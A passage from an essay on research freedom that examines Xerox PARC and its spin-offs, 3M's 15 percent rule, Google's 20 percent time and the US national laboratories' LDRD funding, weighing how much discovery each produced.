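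### Did Xerox waste the rest?

Critics usually say that Xerox invented the personal computer and let others sell it. In August 1976 the company turned down a proposal to mass-produce the Alto. Until that year it had no organisation for turning PARC's prototypes into products. Warren Teitelman, a PARC researcher, said the researchers had "assumed that someone was going to pick it up". PARC had no equivalent of the systems engineers who connected Bell Labs' research with the telephone network. Its distance from the rest of Xerox had protected it, but had also kept it from making allies. Much of Xerox's corporate staff first met PARC's researchers at a lavish demonstration in Florida in 1977, seven years after the laboratory opened.

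In 1981, Xerox began selling the Star, a descendant of the Alto. One workstation cost $16,995, and a system for three users with a network and printer cost more than $100,000. Customers could not combine the Star with other companies' equipment or software. Steve Jobs of Apple had toured PARC in 1979, and by the time the Star went on sale, Apple had begun work on the Lisa, a computer with a similar display. Larry Tesler, who left PARC for Apple in 1980, said he saw "personal computers happening without us".

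The laser printer's profits are good evidence that PARC was not a bad investment, but weaker evidence against the charge of waste, since a company can recover its costs and still miss a much larger opportunity. However, an Alto priced near Lampson's $40,000 figure would have had few buyers, so rejecting it in 1976 was a less obvious mistake than it now looks. John Seely Brown, who later directed PARC, complained that corporate research attracts "Monday morning quarterbacks" who judge decisions in hindsight.

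Kastelle (2011), in *The Problem with Fitting New Ideas Into Old Business Models*, quotes a better explanation from Gladwell's article. Nathan Myhrvold, a former Microsoft research chief, said that Xerox had done research outside its business model and should not have been surprised to have trouble using it. A fast printer suited Xerox because the company earned money from every page and already had salespeople and repair staff for large machines, but a personal computer did not fit that business.

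The researchers disagreed about what Xerox had promised them. Kay said that turning their work into products was never part of the deal, while Shoup thought PARC was supposed to have a noticeable effect on the product line within five years. Kay partly blamed the researchers themselves. They had meant to replace the Altos after three years with machines ten times faster. When the time came, there was no money for that, and they spent their energy trying to get old inventions to market instead of starting new ones.

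### The companies that left

Henry Chesbrough traced 35 companies that carried technology out of Xerox's laboratories over the 20 years from 1979. To count, a company had to be a new, legally separate business, take at least one Xerox researcher with it, and use technology that a Xerox laboratory had worked on for at least a year. He and Richard Rosenbloom then compared six of them in detail.

| Company | What it took from Xerox | How it made its sales | What became of it |
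|---|---|---|---|
| 3Com, 1979 | Ethernet | Add-on cards for IBM PCs, through independent dealers | Worth about $17 billion in June 2000 |
| Metaphor, 1982 | Tools for searching company databases | Complete systems, through its own sales force | IBM bought it in 1991 for less than investors had put in |
| Adobe, 1983 | A language for describing printed pages | Software licences to computer and printer makers | Worth over $15 billion in June 2000 |
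| SynOptics, 1985 | Faster Ethernet | Equipment that used customers' existing IBM wiring | Commercial success |
| Documentum, 1990 | Document management | Software for customers' existing equipment | Worth $323 million after its first day of trading in 1996 |
| LiveWorks, 1992 | Electronic whiteboards | Complete systems, partly through Xerox's sales force | Closed in 1997 after losing tens of millions |

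Xerox was worth roughly $13 billion in June 2000, and 3Com and Adobe together were worth about two and a half times as much as the company their founders had left. Xerox had deliberately licensed its Ethernet patents to 3Com for only $1,000 because it wanted Ethernet to become a common standard, so that its printers and workstations could connect to another manufacturer's computers. Adobe's founders, John Warnock and Charles Geschke, spent more than a year arguing that Xerox should make its page language an open standard too, but the head of the printing division could not see how Xerox would make money by giving it away.

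The sum of these values is not a fair measure of Xerox's loss. June 2000 was close to the height of a technology share boom, and the prices reflected years of later work and investment. Adobe and 3Com also had to abandon their first plans, which resembled Xerox's way of doing business. Adobe meant to sell complete publishing systems until Jobs insisted that he only wanted the software. If Xerox had kept the technology, it would probably have sold it the old way and earned much less.

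Chesbrough and Rosenbloom chose their six cases for variety and already knew how each had turned out, so the cases illustrate their explanation more than they test it. The full set of 35 companies offers somewhat stronger evidence. Chesbrough (2003), in *The governance and performance of Xerox's technology spin-off companies*, found that companies with more venture capitalists on their boards did better financially, while those with a Xerox insider as chief executive did worse. Venture capitalists may have picked the more promising companies. But interviews suggested that Xerox's management kept its spin-offs looking for customers close to its existing business, while outside investors let them search more widely. Xerox could still profit from a spin-off by keeping shares in it. When Documentum went public, Xerox held more than 30 percent of it, a stake worth about $100 million at the end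 of the first day.

Some of the gains went to people who had never paid Xerox anything. Lynn Conway of PARC and Carver Mead of Caltech worked out a simpler way to design computer chips, then used PARC's computers and printers to produce a textbook on it. By 1985 more than 100 universities were teaching the method.

In 2002 Xerox turned PARC into a wholly owned subsidiary, making the laboratory responsible for its own profits and losses after more than 30 years as a cost to its parent. Management Innovation eXchange's *Innovation as business* reports that PARC first planned to fund itself with patent royalties, but the income was too unpredictable. In April 2023 Xerox (2023) announced that it was donating PARC to SRI International, a nonprofit research institute, so that it could concentrate on its printing, digital and IT services. Quartz's *Two innovation powerhouses in Silicon Valley are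 joining forces* reported that about 150 employees were to move. The following year SRI made the former PARC its Future Concepts division.

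## What did 3M's 15 percent rule and Google's 20 percent time produce?

Xerox gave one laboratory unusual freedom, while 3M and Google offered a smaller amount to thousands of people who also had ordinary jobs to do. 3M's policy helped produce the Post-it Note, as people usually say, although the adhesive behind it came out of assigned work. Gmail was an assigned project from the start, even though people usually credit it to Google's policy.

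### A rule that began with disobedience

3M started in 1902 as a Minnesota mining company whose founders had mistaken a nearly worthless mineral for a valuable abrasive. It survived by making sandpaper. William McKnight joined as an assistant bookkeeper in 1907 and later became president. According to 3M's centenary history (3M, 2002), he thought that managers who attack every mistake kill initiative, and that delegating work meant letting good people do it in their own way.

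McKnight did not always manage this himself. In 1921 the company hired Richard Drew, an engineering school dropout, to check raw materials and test sandpaper. Drew took samples to a car body shop, where he heard painters swearing at the tape they used to paint cars in two colours. It either pulled the paint off or left adhesive behind. Drew promised them a better tape without knowing how to make one. McKnight ordered him back to sandpaper after he had experimented for some weeks, but Drew kept going, and 3M brought out his masking tape in 1925.

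Les Krogh, a later head of research at 3M, traced the 15 percent rule to this episode. McKnight and Richard Carlton, who ran the company's technical work, decided afterwards that technical staff should be free to disagree with management and do some experimenting on their own. The rule therefore authorized a practice that had begun as bootlegging. It also rested on one success. 3M remembers Drew's disobedience because the tape sold, but nobody kept a list of the employees who ignored orders and produced nothing.

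### What 3M's staff could actually do

3M's 15 percent rule encourages technical employees to spend up to 15 percent of their hours, or six hours in a 40-hour week, on their own projects, whatever their assignment. They did not have to tell a manager what the project was, according to *3M Corporation*, a 2002 case study from the Tuck School of Business.

But assigned work seems to have come first. When technical people from other large companies asked Krogh how 3M could allow so much freedom and still meet its deadlines, he answered that employees would take their 15 percent on weekends if they had to. Roger Appeldorn, a 3M scientist, remembered someone asking at a staff meeting whether he could pursue an idea unrelated to his own part of the business. The vice president of research told him that the laboratory and its equipment were there to use, and that he was welcome to do it "on your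 own time". A picture caption in the centenary history even equates the 15 percent with two daily coffee breaks plus lunch, which, taken literally, would include no working time.

Access to the laboratory may have mattered more than the hours, and it was limited too. 3M credits 15 percent time for an invention by Len Volin, an engineer who wanted to cut adhesive tape into rolls as the machine made it, without first winding it onto a huge roll and storing it. He made the first model out of his child's Tinkertoys. His department was short of laboratory space, so he assembled the first working prototype in the hallway of a house he was still building. 3M eventually installed seven of the machines, and Volin estimated that each saved $1 million a year.

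An employee who needed money could ask his own business unit and, if it refused, any other unit in the company. Bob Vytlacil, another engineer with an idea for cutting tape, got six divisions to help pay for his prototype while his own boss was telling him to work on something more promising or lose his job. 3M made it easier to get a second opinion than Xerox had for Gary Starkweather and his laser printer.

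If every unit said no, the employee could apply for a Genesis Grant, which 3M introduced in the 1980s for projects that did not yet qualify for a normal budget. According to Tuck School of Business, 3M awarded about 90 grants a year of up to $50,000 each, or about $4.5 million at most. 3M was spending 6 to 7 percent of its sales on research and development, or at least $1 billion in 2000, so the grants took less than half a percent of that. One team used two grants to develop a film made of many thin layers, which reflects light unusually well and can brighten computer displays.

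Managers also had a financial reason to listen. 3M required 30 percent of each business unit's revenue to come from products introduced in the previous four years, and it tied the unit's bonuses to the target. In 2000 the company reached nearly 35 percent. PARC's researchers had assumed that somebody at Xerox would pick up their inventions, whereas 3M's managers needed a steady supply of new products to earn their full bonuses.

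3M's centenary history doesn't really support the claim by Bill Coyne, another former head of research, that most of the inventions 3M depends on came from the kind of individual initiative that the 15 percent rule encourages. 3M bought its waterproof sandpaper from an outside inventor. Managers told a young chemist, George Swenson, to make coloured roofing granules that would not fade, and these became the company's first separate division. Acrylate adhesives, which led to a large family of products, came from a wartime search for rubber substitutes.

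Some of 3M's most productive free research also happened outside the rule. When McKnight noticed that Drew had become unhappy in the growing tape business, he let Drew hire a few people and go back to inventing. Drew filled his small laboratory with colleagues who didn't fit anywhere else and let them work full time on almost anything. Arthur Fry, who later developed the Post-it Note, said that this group's technologies accounted for 20 percent of 3M's sales in 2000. That is one employee's claim, and no published breakdown supports it. If it is even roughly right, 3M may have gained more from Drew's group, a small version of Bell Labs' research department, than from everyone else's six hours a week.

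### The Post-it Note

In 1968 Spencer Silver was on a five-person 3M team assigned to develop stronger adhesives for the aerospace industry, according to Flavell-While's *Spencer Silver and Arthur Fry*. In one experiment he added more than the recommended amount of the chemical that links the adhesive's molecules. The resulting adhesive formed tiny spheres that would not dissolve. A surface coated with them grips quickly but weakly, as if resting on marbles, so it peels off without damage and sticks again.

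Silver was doing his job when he made this discovery. In remarks to CNN reprinted in University of Colorado Boulder's *Origins* (2013), he said that developing new adhesives was part of his work, but that the company wanted "bigger, stronger, tougher" ones. He had enough freedom to try an odd recipe and keep studying a result useless for gluing aeroplanes. Most research chemists would probably expect that much freedom without any special rule.

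3M used the adhesive on a bulletin board that needed no pins, then moved Silver to other projects. He spent the next few years giving talks around the company, hoping someone would think of a better use. He needed some free time to do this, but he also needed an audience. Since 1951, 3M had run a Technical Forum where scientists from different divisions described their work and their failures. Without something like it, Silver might never have reached the person who needed his adhesive, however much free time he had.

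Fry worked in the tape division. Fry and Silver (2010), in *First Person*, recall that he heard about the adhesive from a colleague on a golf course and went to one of Silver's seminars. He had no use for it until 1973, when he got tired of bookmarks falling out of his hymn book at choir practice. He got a sample the next day and made a bookmark that stuck. It left adhesive on the page, so he had to find a way to anchor the adhesive's spheres to the bookmark.

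The 15 percent rule clearly played a part here. Flavell-While says it allowed Fry to start experimenting during working hours, and 3M says he used his 15 percent time for months to solve technical and manufacturing problems. His boss, Bob Molenda, helped him find more time and money. How much Fry needed the rule is harder to judge, because his ordinary job was to identify new products and build businesses around them, and a sticky bookmark was hardly an unusual project for someone in the tape division. The rule let him begin without asking, but Molenda might well have said yes if he had asked.

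The bookmark was not much of a product, since colleagues liked it but didn't use many. Then Fry wrote a question on a piece of one and stuck it to the front of a report, and his supervisor wrote the answer on the same piece and sent it back. Fry realised that he had invented a note. Ray Hunder had already experimented with a memo pad with adhesive along one edge in Drew's laboratory at 3M, but nobody had turned the idea into a business.

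Fry took three years to convince management. Market research predicted few customers, so he handed out pads inside 3M and logged their use. People used 7 to 20 pads a year, compared with about one roll of Magic Tape, the product that funded his work. Bringing the notes to market took another three years, largely because 3M had no machine that could apply a precise amount of adhesive to something as uneven as paper.

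In 1977 the company tested the notes in four cities, with disappointing results. Joe Ramey, a vice president, visited one of the test markets and found that people did not understand the product until they used it. He bypassed the normal approval process by getting money for free samples directly from the chief executive. In Boise, Idaho, 95 percent of the people who tried the samples said they would buy more. 3M launched the Post-it Note nationally in April 1980, twelve years after Silver's experiment.

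Fry's 15 percent time covered a short but important part of those twelve years, when his idea was vague and a manager could easily have rejected it. Staff did most of the other work as part of their regular jobs, including discovering the adhesive, designing the machines and marketing the product.

### Google's version

The 2004 founders' letter offered 20 percent time to "our employees", but engineers were best placed to use it. *How Google Works*, by Schmidt and Rosenberg, two of Google's senior executives at the time, describes it as a programme for engineers. Nobody could forbid a side project as long as it did not interfere with the engineer's regular job, which Schmidt and Rosenberg saw as a check on overbearing managers. People could also save up the time, and one product manager spent a whole summer on a project. Schmidt and Rosenberg add that engineers rarely used the time for anything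 extravagant, because programmers tend to write code when left alone. Hiring kept the work relevant at Google much as it had at Bell Labs.

Schmidt and Rosenberg used the same 120 percent figure as Marissa Mayer because people often did the work at night and on weekends. But they meant it as praise for the policy, which they thought was more about freedom than hours.

Google could offer its engineers resources as well as time. It told its future shareholders that its large computing resources and existing audience let individuals make a difference. An engineer could test an idea on equipment that few people outside the company could afford, and could build on software that colleagues had already written. The first version of Gmail, though not a 20 percent project, shows how much this helped. Paul Buchheit built it in a day by pointing the search software from his previous project at his own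 email.

Launching a product took far more computing power than building a prototype. Buchheit could not get many machines for Gmail because colleagues doubted that it was ready to launch, but it could not launch without more machines. Gmail finally opened to the public on about 300 old computers that nobody else at Google wanted. An engineer with an unofficial project would presumably have had an even weaker claim on new machines.

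The 20 percent rule is easy to confuse with another Google formula from the same period. In February 2005, chief executive Eric Schmidt told financial analysts that the company aimed to divide its product investment 70-20-10 (Hicks, 2005, *Google Reveals Its Product Formula*). Seventy percent would go to search and advertising, 20 percent to related products such as desktop search, and 10 percent to experiments that might never find users or make money. Schmidt said the formula came from Sergey Brin's calculations and that Google was already close to following it.

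The 20 percent rule let engineers choose some of their own work, but the 70-20-10 formula sorted Google's work by subject, regardless of who chose it. An engineer who spent free Fridays improving search added to the 70 percent, while someone Google had assigned full time to desktop search counted toward the formula's 20 percent. The split therefore can't be used to measure how much undirected work Google's staff did.

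### Which Google products began in free time?

Journalists have credited Google's 20 percent time with a fairly standard list of products. Boulton (2008), in *Google’s 20 Percent Time Projects Pay Dividends for the Rest of Us*, named Gmail, Google News and the messaging service Google Talk. Other lists include AdSense, which places advertisements on other companies' websites, and Google Suggest, which guesses the rest of a search as someone types.

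Gmail was an assigned project, not a product of 20 percent time. "It was an official charge," its creator, Paul Buchheit, told McCracken (2014) in *How Gmail Happened*. He told the podcast The Social Radars that in the summer of 2001 Larry Page, frustrated by slow progress, got rid of Google's engineering managers and handed projects directly to engineers. Page and the head of engineering called Buchheit in and told him to build some kind of email product. Buchheit also told CrazyEngineers that Google had asked him to do it.

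Schmidt and Rosenberg nevertheless call Gmail a 20 percent project. Buchheit is the better source because he received the assignment himself. The founders' letter, published the year Gmail launched, also supports him, though only by omission. It praised Gmail at some length, but its examples of work that began in 20 percent time were AdSense for content and Google News.

Google chose the goal for Gmail and gave Buchheit considerable freedom in how to pursue it, but the project is easy to mistake for a personal one done in 20 percent time. Buchheit had tried to build web-based email in college, long before Google asked him to, and he worked on Gmail only part time at first because he was finishing something else. The project had a code name, and most of the company knew nothing about it for much of its development. Many colleagues who did know wanted Google to drop it.

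AdSense is a mixed case. The founders' letter credits it to 20 percent time. Buchheit told The Social Radars that he made the first version as "a side project of Gmail". He built it to show ads that matched the contents of an email, and colleagues then pointed out that it would also work on the rest of the web. The *Paul Buchheit* chapter of Founders at Work describes the prototype as part of his work on Gmail, and a later Google publication says that AdSense began when one engineer put ads in Gmail. These accounts are compatible if nobody asked Buchheit for an advertising system, but the idea still came from someone trying to make his assigned product work.

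Buchheit had done something similar before. While building a shopping search that Google never released, he noticed in records of people's searches that most users spelled as badly as he did, so he added a feature that suggested corrections. He later asked job candidates how they would improve it. Noam Shazeer gave such a good answer that Google hired him, and he built a far better version in his first two weeks. Nobody had planned the original feature, but Buchheit found the problem through his assigned work, not on a day set aside for free research.

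The claim that Google News came from 20 percent time rests on Google's word. The founders' letter says only that someone "prototyped" it in that time, and Schmidt and Rosenberg repeat the claim without adding detail. There is no particular reason to doubt it, but Google executives were wrong about Gmail.

Google Suggest has the clearest story of the four. In the summer of 2004, an engineer named Kevin Gibbs wrote a prototype in what Schmidt and Rosenberg call "his spare time" and sent it to an email list where staff shared new ideas. Several engineers liked it and joined him, much as researchers at PARC had recruited one another, and Google eventually released the feature worldwide. Schmidt and Rosenberg don't say whether Gibbs worked on it during the day or in the evening, and they treat the two as much the same.

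They tell a similar story about Dan Ratner, an engineer on Street View, Google's collection of photographs taken from cars. On a trip to Spain, he had to walk to his hotel through alleys too narrow for a taxi. When he got home, he started a 20 percent project to mount the cameras on a tricycle. Nobody had assigned him the idea, but it was a natural one for somebody who already worked on the cars. If these examples are typical, 20 percent time was best at producing additions to what Google already did.

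### How much came from how little?

Laszlo Bock, Google's head of personnel, wrote in his book that only about 10 percent of staff were using 20 percent time when the company last checked, according to Business Insider's *The truth about Google's famous '20% time' policy*. Google had no written guidelines for the policy, and Bock thought the idea was in some ways more important than the reality. Employees typically put 5 or 10 percent of their time into a new project and gave it more only once it showed results.

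By Bock's figures, very little time went into these projects. If a tenth of the staff each spent a fifth of their time on them, the total would be 2 percent of the company's working hours. At 5 or 10 percent each, it would be between 0.5 and 1 percent, close to the 1.1 percent that Atlassian's developers logged. But Bock was writing after Google had begun to tighten the policy, and he said that its use had gone up and down over the years, so the share of time may have been much higher at its peak.

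Some Google employees have estimated that about half of the company's products began in 20 percent time, although they counted Gmail. Setting that half against the perhaps 2 percent of effort spent in 20 percent time exaggerates the return, because it leaves out most of the work that went into those products.

An invented example with smaller numbers shows why. Suppose a company has 1,000 engineers and launches 100 products in a year. A hundred of the engineers spend a fifth of their time on their own ideas, which adds up to 20 engineer-years, or 2 percent of the company's effort. Ten of the launches began as these side projects. Those ten appear to have taken 2 engineer-years each, while the other 90 took the remaining 980 engineer-years, or about 10.9 each. Free time therefore looks more than five times as productive as the rest of the company's work.

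However, the side projects may have produced only prototypes. Suppose that each of the ten successful ones then needed 8 engineer-years of assigned work before anyone could use it. With those 80 engineer-years included, the ten launches took (20 + 80) ÷ 10, or 10 engineer-years each. The other 90 launches now account for 900 engineer-years, which is also 10 each. The side projects' advantage disappears only because the same work is counted differently.

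The work that follows a first version can be much larger than the first version. Buchheit built the first version of Gmail in one day. Google then spent almost three years on it, with about a dozen people working on it by the launch. If he had happened to build that first version in his 20 percent time, Google could have counted all of Gmail as a product of the policy.

Even with this correction, free time may still have been useful. A prototype that takes only a few days can be the reason a product exists. If nobody would have thought of Google Suggest without Gibbs's experiment, his few weeks or months contributed much more than their share of the hours. Counting launches cannot settle whether free time was useful, because it does not show what Google's engineers would have launched if they had spent that time on assigned work.

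### Unpaid invention

Much of this work happened in the evenings, so one can fairly object that the rules got employees to invent things for the company in unpaid hours. Krogh expected people to use their weekends, and Volin built his machine at home. Silver and Fry received no royalties from the Post-it Note, although 3M made a fortune from it. In Google's *2005 Founders' Letter*, Page thanked employees who had gone "far beyond the call of duty" and gave Gmail and AdSense as examples of what the company gained.

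The companies reply that they rewarded success in other ways. According to the same letter, Google gave about $45 million in stock to 11 projects in 2005, or roughly $4 million per project. 3M offered raises and promotions, and the person behind a successful product could end up running the business that sold it. If a product failed, 3M guaranteed the team members their old jobs. It also limited payments to inventors so that they would share ideas freely. Silver spent years offering his adhesive to anyone who could use it, and an inventor protecting a share of the profits might have been more secretive.

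This answer is reasonable for people whose projects succeeded. But Google's founders said that most risky projects fizzle, and an engineer who gave up a year of evenings to one of those usually gained only experience. The stock awards were also not specifically for 20 percent projects. The objection is much weaker when a manager makes room for the work during the week, as Molenda did for Fry. Otherwise, the employee supplies the time and takes most of the risk, while the company owns the result.

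## How do US national laboratories fund their scientists' own ideas?

Scientists at the US national laboratories can apply for money, equipment and paid working time to pursue their own ideas through a programme called Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD). They need approval before they start, unlike employees at 3M and Google, who could start a project without asking but often had to find the hours themselves. Two-thirds of the $1.01 billion spent on LDRD in fiscal 2025 went to Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three laboratories that look after the country's nuclear weapons.

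### A charge on other people's research

The laboratories fund Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD) through a charge on sponsors' work rather than a separate budget line. The Department of Energy puts the 2025 rate at Los Alamos at 5.54 percent, so a sponsor who ordered $1 million of research there paid about $55,000 extra for projects the sponsor would not choose.

The laboratories have done some research of their own choosing since the time when the Atomic Energy Commission ran them. In 1977, Congress gave this practice a specific legal basis by letting laboratory directors spend a "reasonable amount" of their operating budgets on projects that employees suggested. GAO (1990), which audits federal programmes for Congress, proposed replacing this vague phrase with a definite ceiling. Congress later set a ceiling and has changed it several times.

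| Fiscal year | Limit on LDRD, as a share of funds | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 6 percent | Covered laboratories with national security funding |
| 2000 | 4 percent | Laboratories could not charge environmental clean-up money |
| 2001 | 6 percent | The department had to publish yearly accounts |
| 2006 | 8 percent | Projects had to pay their share of overhead |
| 2014 | 6 percent | Projects still paid overhead |
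| 2016 | 5 to 7 percent at the weapons laboratories, 6 percent elsewhere | First minimum |
| 2017 | No change | Weapons laboratories could no longer spend LDRD money on general overhead |

The overhead rule affects how much money is left for research. If overhead took a quarter of a project's money, the 8 percent limit of 2006 paid for as much research as 6 percent had before, which was roughly what Congress intended. At the same rate, the cut to 6 percent in 2014 left only 4.5 percent for research. The 2017 ban on overhead began as a three-year trial, and Congress later made it permanent. In December 2025 Congress moved the weapons laboratories' range to a new section of the U.S. Code, *Laboratory-directed research and development programs* (2025), but kept it at 5 to 7 percent.

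### From proposal to award

GAO picked 25 LDRD projects at random for its audit *National Laboratories* (2001). In one, researchers at Argonne National Laboratory wanted to make magnetic wires 20 billionths of a metre across, and eventually as thin as an atom, to learn how size affects magnetism. They hoped the work would lead to smaller electronic parts.

A project like this starts when the laboratory calls for proposals. Researchers apply under one of several categories, and this team chose Argonne's competition for more innovative ideas. A panel of managers and specialists ranks the proposals, usually with help from outside experts if nobody on the panel knows the subject. The laboratory's director then selects projects, and the selection goes to the Department of Energy's local office and then to its headquarters. The Argonne team asked for two years of funding and got $65,000 for the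 first. Federal officials sometimes wanted clearer paperwork, but GAO found that they rarely stopped a project the laboratory had chosen.

Argonne still chooses projects by written proposal and peer review (Sullivan, 2026, *2025 LDRD Annual Report*). *LDRD Program Overview FY25* (2026), from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, says the lab's leaders spend a combined 3,000 hours on this kind of review, or about a year and a half of one person's full-time work.

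Grants are large compared with anything 3M or Google offered for a side project. A typical exploratory project at Los Alamos gets about $350,000 a year for three years, the usual maximum. Researchers with a very uncertain idea can apply for a "seedling" of about $150,000 and spend 12 months on the part most likely to fail. Senior staff check on projects while they run, and the laboratory reports the results annually. Sandia's report for 2000, for example, listed what each project had produced, using 11 numerical measures.

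### Whose ideas are they?

Much of the money goes to ideas that managers have asked for. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *FY25 Annual Progress Report* calls Exploratory Research its main channel for "purely bottom-up creativity", but that category received only 25 percent of the programme's research funds. Another 36 percent went to bigger projects that follow the laboratory's strategic plan, and 22 percent went to initiatives that senior leaders champion, for which the programme office invites a proposal without competition. Even counting grants for postdocs and early-career staff, only about a third of the money clearly goes to ideas that started with researchers. Livermore puts just over half of its money into its exploratory category, though applicants also have to explain how their work fits the laboratory's priorities.

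LDRD also concentrates freedom in a small group. GAO's *Federal Research* (2016) found that the three weapons laboratories had 28,143 employees in 2015, of whom 16.2 percent charged at least one hour to LDRD and only 3.6 percent charged half their time or more. These are shares of all employees, so the shares among scientists must be higher. Still, LDRD leaves out most employees, whereas 3M's rule nominally covered every technical employee. Researchers who do receive LDRD time can use it, because the project they charge it to has money to pay for it. Los Alamos's Distinguished Postdoctoral Fellows come closest to the freedom of PARC, with a full salary for three years and considerable liberty to follow their own ideas.

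### Taking credit

The laboratories say that LDRD produces far more than its share of their results. Los Alamos and Livermore reported these figures for 2025:

| | Los Alamos | Livermore |
|---|---|---|
| LDRD's cost compared with the laboratory's other costs | 5.5% | 5.9% |
| Patents linked to LDRD | 9 of 31 (29%) | 88 of 147 (60%) |
| Journal papers linked to LDRD | 830 of 2,157 (38%) | 407 of 1,079 (38%) |
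| R&D 100 Awards linked to LDRD, over ten years | 47 of 75 (63%) | 14 of 31 (45%) |
| Postdocs with LDRD support | 439 of 701 (63%) | 205 (55%) |
| Postdocs hired as staff who had LDRD support | 39 of 65 (60%) | 48 (76%) |

Sandia National Laboratories' *Laboratory Directed Research and Development 2025 Annual Report* (2026) links 70 percent of Sandia's R&D 100 Awards over 20 years to LDRD. These awards are a trade magazine's annual prizes for new technology. The report also credits the programme with 416 papers and 33 patents in 2025. The laboratories' patent figures are not quite comparable, because Los Alamos counts only American patents and Livermore includes foreign ones.

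The laboratories give LDRD credit for anything with "LDRD roots", meaning that at least one LDRD project was essential to it. This rule is sensible for tracing where an invention came from, but poor for dividing the credit among its funders. An invention that needed one LDRD grant and then ten years of money from a weapons programme would count entirely as an LDRD success, although the weapons programme could claim all of it by the same rule. Crediting all of a Google product to the free time that produced its prototype has the same problem.

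The rules for counting people are even looser. A postdoc counts as having LDRD support after charging 10 percent of their time to it, or about four hours a week. Los Alamos counts Larry Hill's 2025 American Physical Society fellowship as having LDRD roots, although he had worked on high explosives for 33 years by then and did not join an LDRD project until 2016.

Livermore goes further, claiming that LDRD contributes more "dollar for dollar" than any of its other programmes. But a weapons laboratory spends much of its budget on work that isn't meant to produce papers, and Los Alamos's count covers only unclassified ones. Strong researchers are also more likely to win LDRD's competitions, and many of them would presumably have published a good deal anyway. The programme probably does produce more than 5 percent of the laboratories' open science, but the published figures can't show how much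 more.

### Filming an explosion with protons

One well-documented case is more persuasive than these totals. Weapons scientists at Los Alamos need to see how dense metals behave as explosives crush them. In 1995 the physicist Chris Morris began an LDRD project to test whether protons could be used to image this. Protons can pass through dense material, and magnets focus those that emerge onto a plate that turns their energy into light. High-speed cameras then record a series of frames, which traditional flash X-rays could not provide.

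Morris's team built its first device around a magnetic lens from a beamline for cancer research. In a second LDRD project, begun in 1997, the team filmed the burning front moving through a high explosive. By the early 2000s Los Alamos had a full facility for the technique, and a project begun in 2011 helped sharpen its resolution from about 200 micrometres to 50. In September 2025 the facility ran the first experiment in a new programme to film plutonium in motion, which it had last done in 2007. The weapons programme uses such data to check its physics models.

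Los Alamos chose this story to show LDRD at its best, so it can't be used to judge what a grant usually produces. It does show how long-running research can continue despite a three-year limit. The laboratory lists nine LDRD projects in the technique's history. Each was fairly short, but researchers could apply again when they had a new question.

### The "tax"

In the early 2000s, the House Appropriations Committee objected in detail to how LDRD was funded. It complained that the laboratories took the money from every programme before funding other work, which put LDRD in a "completely protected funding category" at everyone else's expense. In 2000 the committee told the Department of Energy to request the money as a separate line in each account, so that Congress could weigh it against other research. It also wanted to keep the limit on LDRD at 4 percent. The House and Senate finally agreed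 to restore the limit to 6 percent and ask for yearly accounts, and LDRD remained part of overhead.

Three years later the committee took up a complaint from outside agencies that hire the department's laboratories. GAO's *Federal Research* (2004) explains that the law requires the department to recover the full cost of such work, including LDRD. The department had these agencies sign a statement that LDRD benefited them and was a lawful use of their money. The committee's investigators found that only a little more than half of the agencies could reliably certify that the use was lawful. Most signed anyway because they saw no real alternative.

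The department now checks whether its defence, non-defence and homeland security sponsors each get relevant research worth at least what they paid in. It concluded that they did in 2025, but this test is easy to pass because one project can count for all three groups. If the three groups together pay $100 and every project is relevant to all of them, each group is counted as receiving $100 of research.

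All 25 projects in GAO's 2001 sample met the department's guidelines, but the auditors were more critical of the evidence of benefit. Some laboratories reported more than a dozen measures of success and others only five, so Congress could not readily judge the value of the whole programme. Many laboratory officials replied that success stories were the best measure, since basic research can take years to produce benefits and a failed project may answer a question that matters later. Both points are true, but success stories don't show how often projects produce nothing useful.

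In 2017, an advisory panel strongly praised the Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD) program but asked for more systematic tracking of its long-term effects (Ambrose, 2017, *DOE Lab-Directed R&D Program Praised in Official Review*). The weapons laboratories agreed on a common set of long-term measures in 2020. Unfortunately, these rely heavily on counting achievements that have roots in LDRD.

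The laboratories' better argument for LDRD is that it helps them recruit. Universities don't teach nuclear weapons science, so the weapons laboratories have to hire good scientists and train them. LDRD lets them offer a young physicist interesting research outside the weapons programme. It also gives new staff something useful to do while they wait for a security clearance, which can take a long time.

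### Why it has lasted

The law alone does not explain why LDRD has survived. Until 2016 it allowed laboratories to spend up to a limit but did not require them to spend anything, and Congress could lower the limit. When Congress cut it to 4 percent in 2000, LDRD spending at the nine largest laboratories with programmes fell from $281 million to $197 million in a year, or about 30 percent. A required minimum has protected the programme at the three weapons laboratories since 2016, but LDRD had already lasted for decades without one.

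The lack of a separate budget line has probably helped more. Because LDRD is funded by a percentage of the laboratories' other work, it grows with them and nobody has to ask for an increase. It cost $542 million in 2015 and nearly twice that ten years later, while its share of the laboratories' budgets stayed a little above 4 percent. A separate line would have had to compete with other programmes every year. It also helps that sponsors, like AT&T's telephone customers, often have no alternative provider.

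Recruitment best explains why the laboratories want the programme so much. In the late 1990s they could all charge up to 6 percent. The weapons laboratories charged close to that, while the others generally stayed below 4 percent. GAO attributed the difference partly to the others already doing more basic science as their ordinary work, so they had less need for a special fund. The pattern mostly held in 2025, when the particle physics laboratory Fermilab charged 0.74 percent, although Princeton's plasma physics laboratory charged almost as much as Livermore, a weapons laboratory.

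None of this shows how many scientists would have come without LDRD. But Congress can worry about who will maintain the nuclear weapons without knowing that number, and in 2016 it set the minimum only for the laboratories that do that work. William Priedhorsky, who directed the programme at Los Alamos, said at the time that LDRD had "both passionate detractors and advocates in Congress", and he took the minimum as a sign that somebody there valued it highly.

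## Did the freedom cause the discoveries?

Freedom probably helps researchers make discoveries when it comes with years of funding and little punishment for early failure. The best evidence comes from a laboratory experiment on pay and a comparison of elite biologists. Neither tested anything like a free day a week, nor did the main studies of slack and unofficial research.

The histories of famous labs can't show whether freedom caused their discoveries. Bell Labs and PARC gave researchers freedom, but they also hired exceptional people, bought them expensive equipment and surrounded them with able colleagues. The same people would presumably have discovered something under closer supervision, and Nelson thought university researchers might have invented the transistor. These labs are also famous because they succeeded, and few people write histories of labs that gave researchers freedom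 but produced no discoveries.

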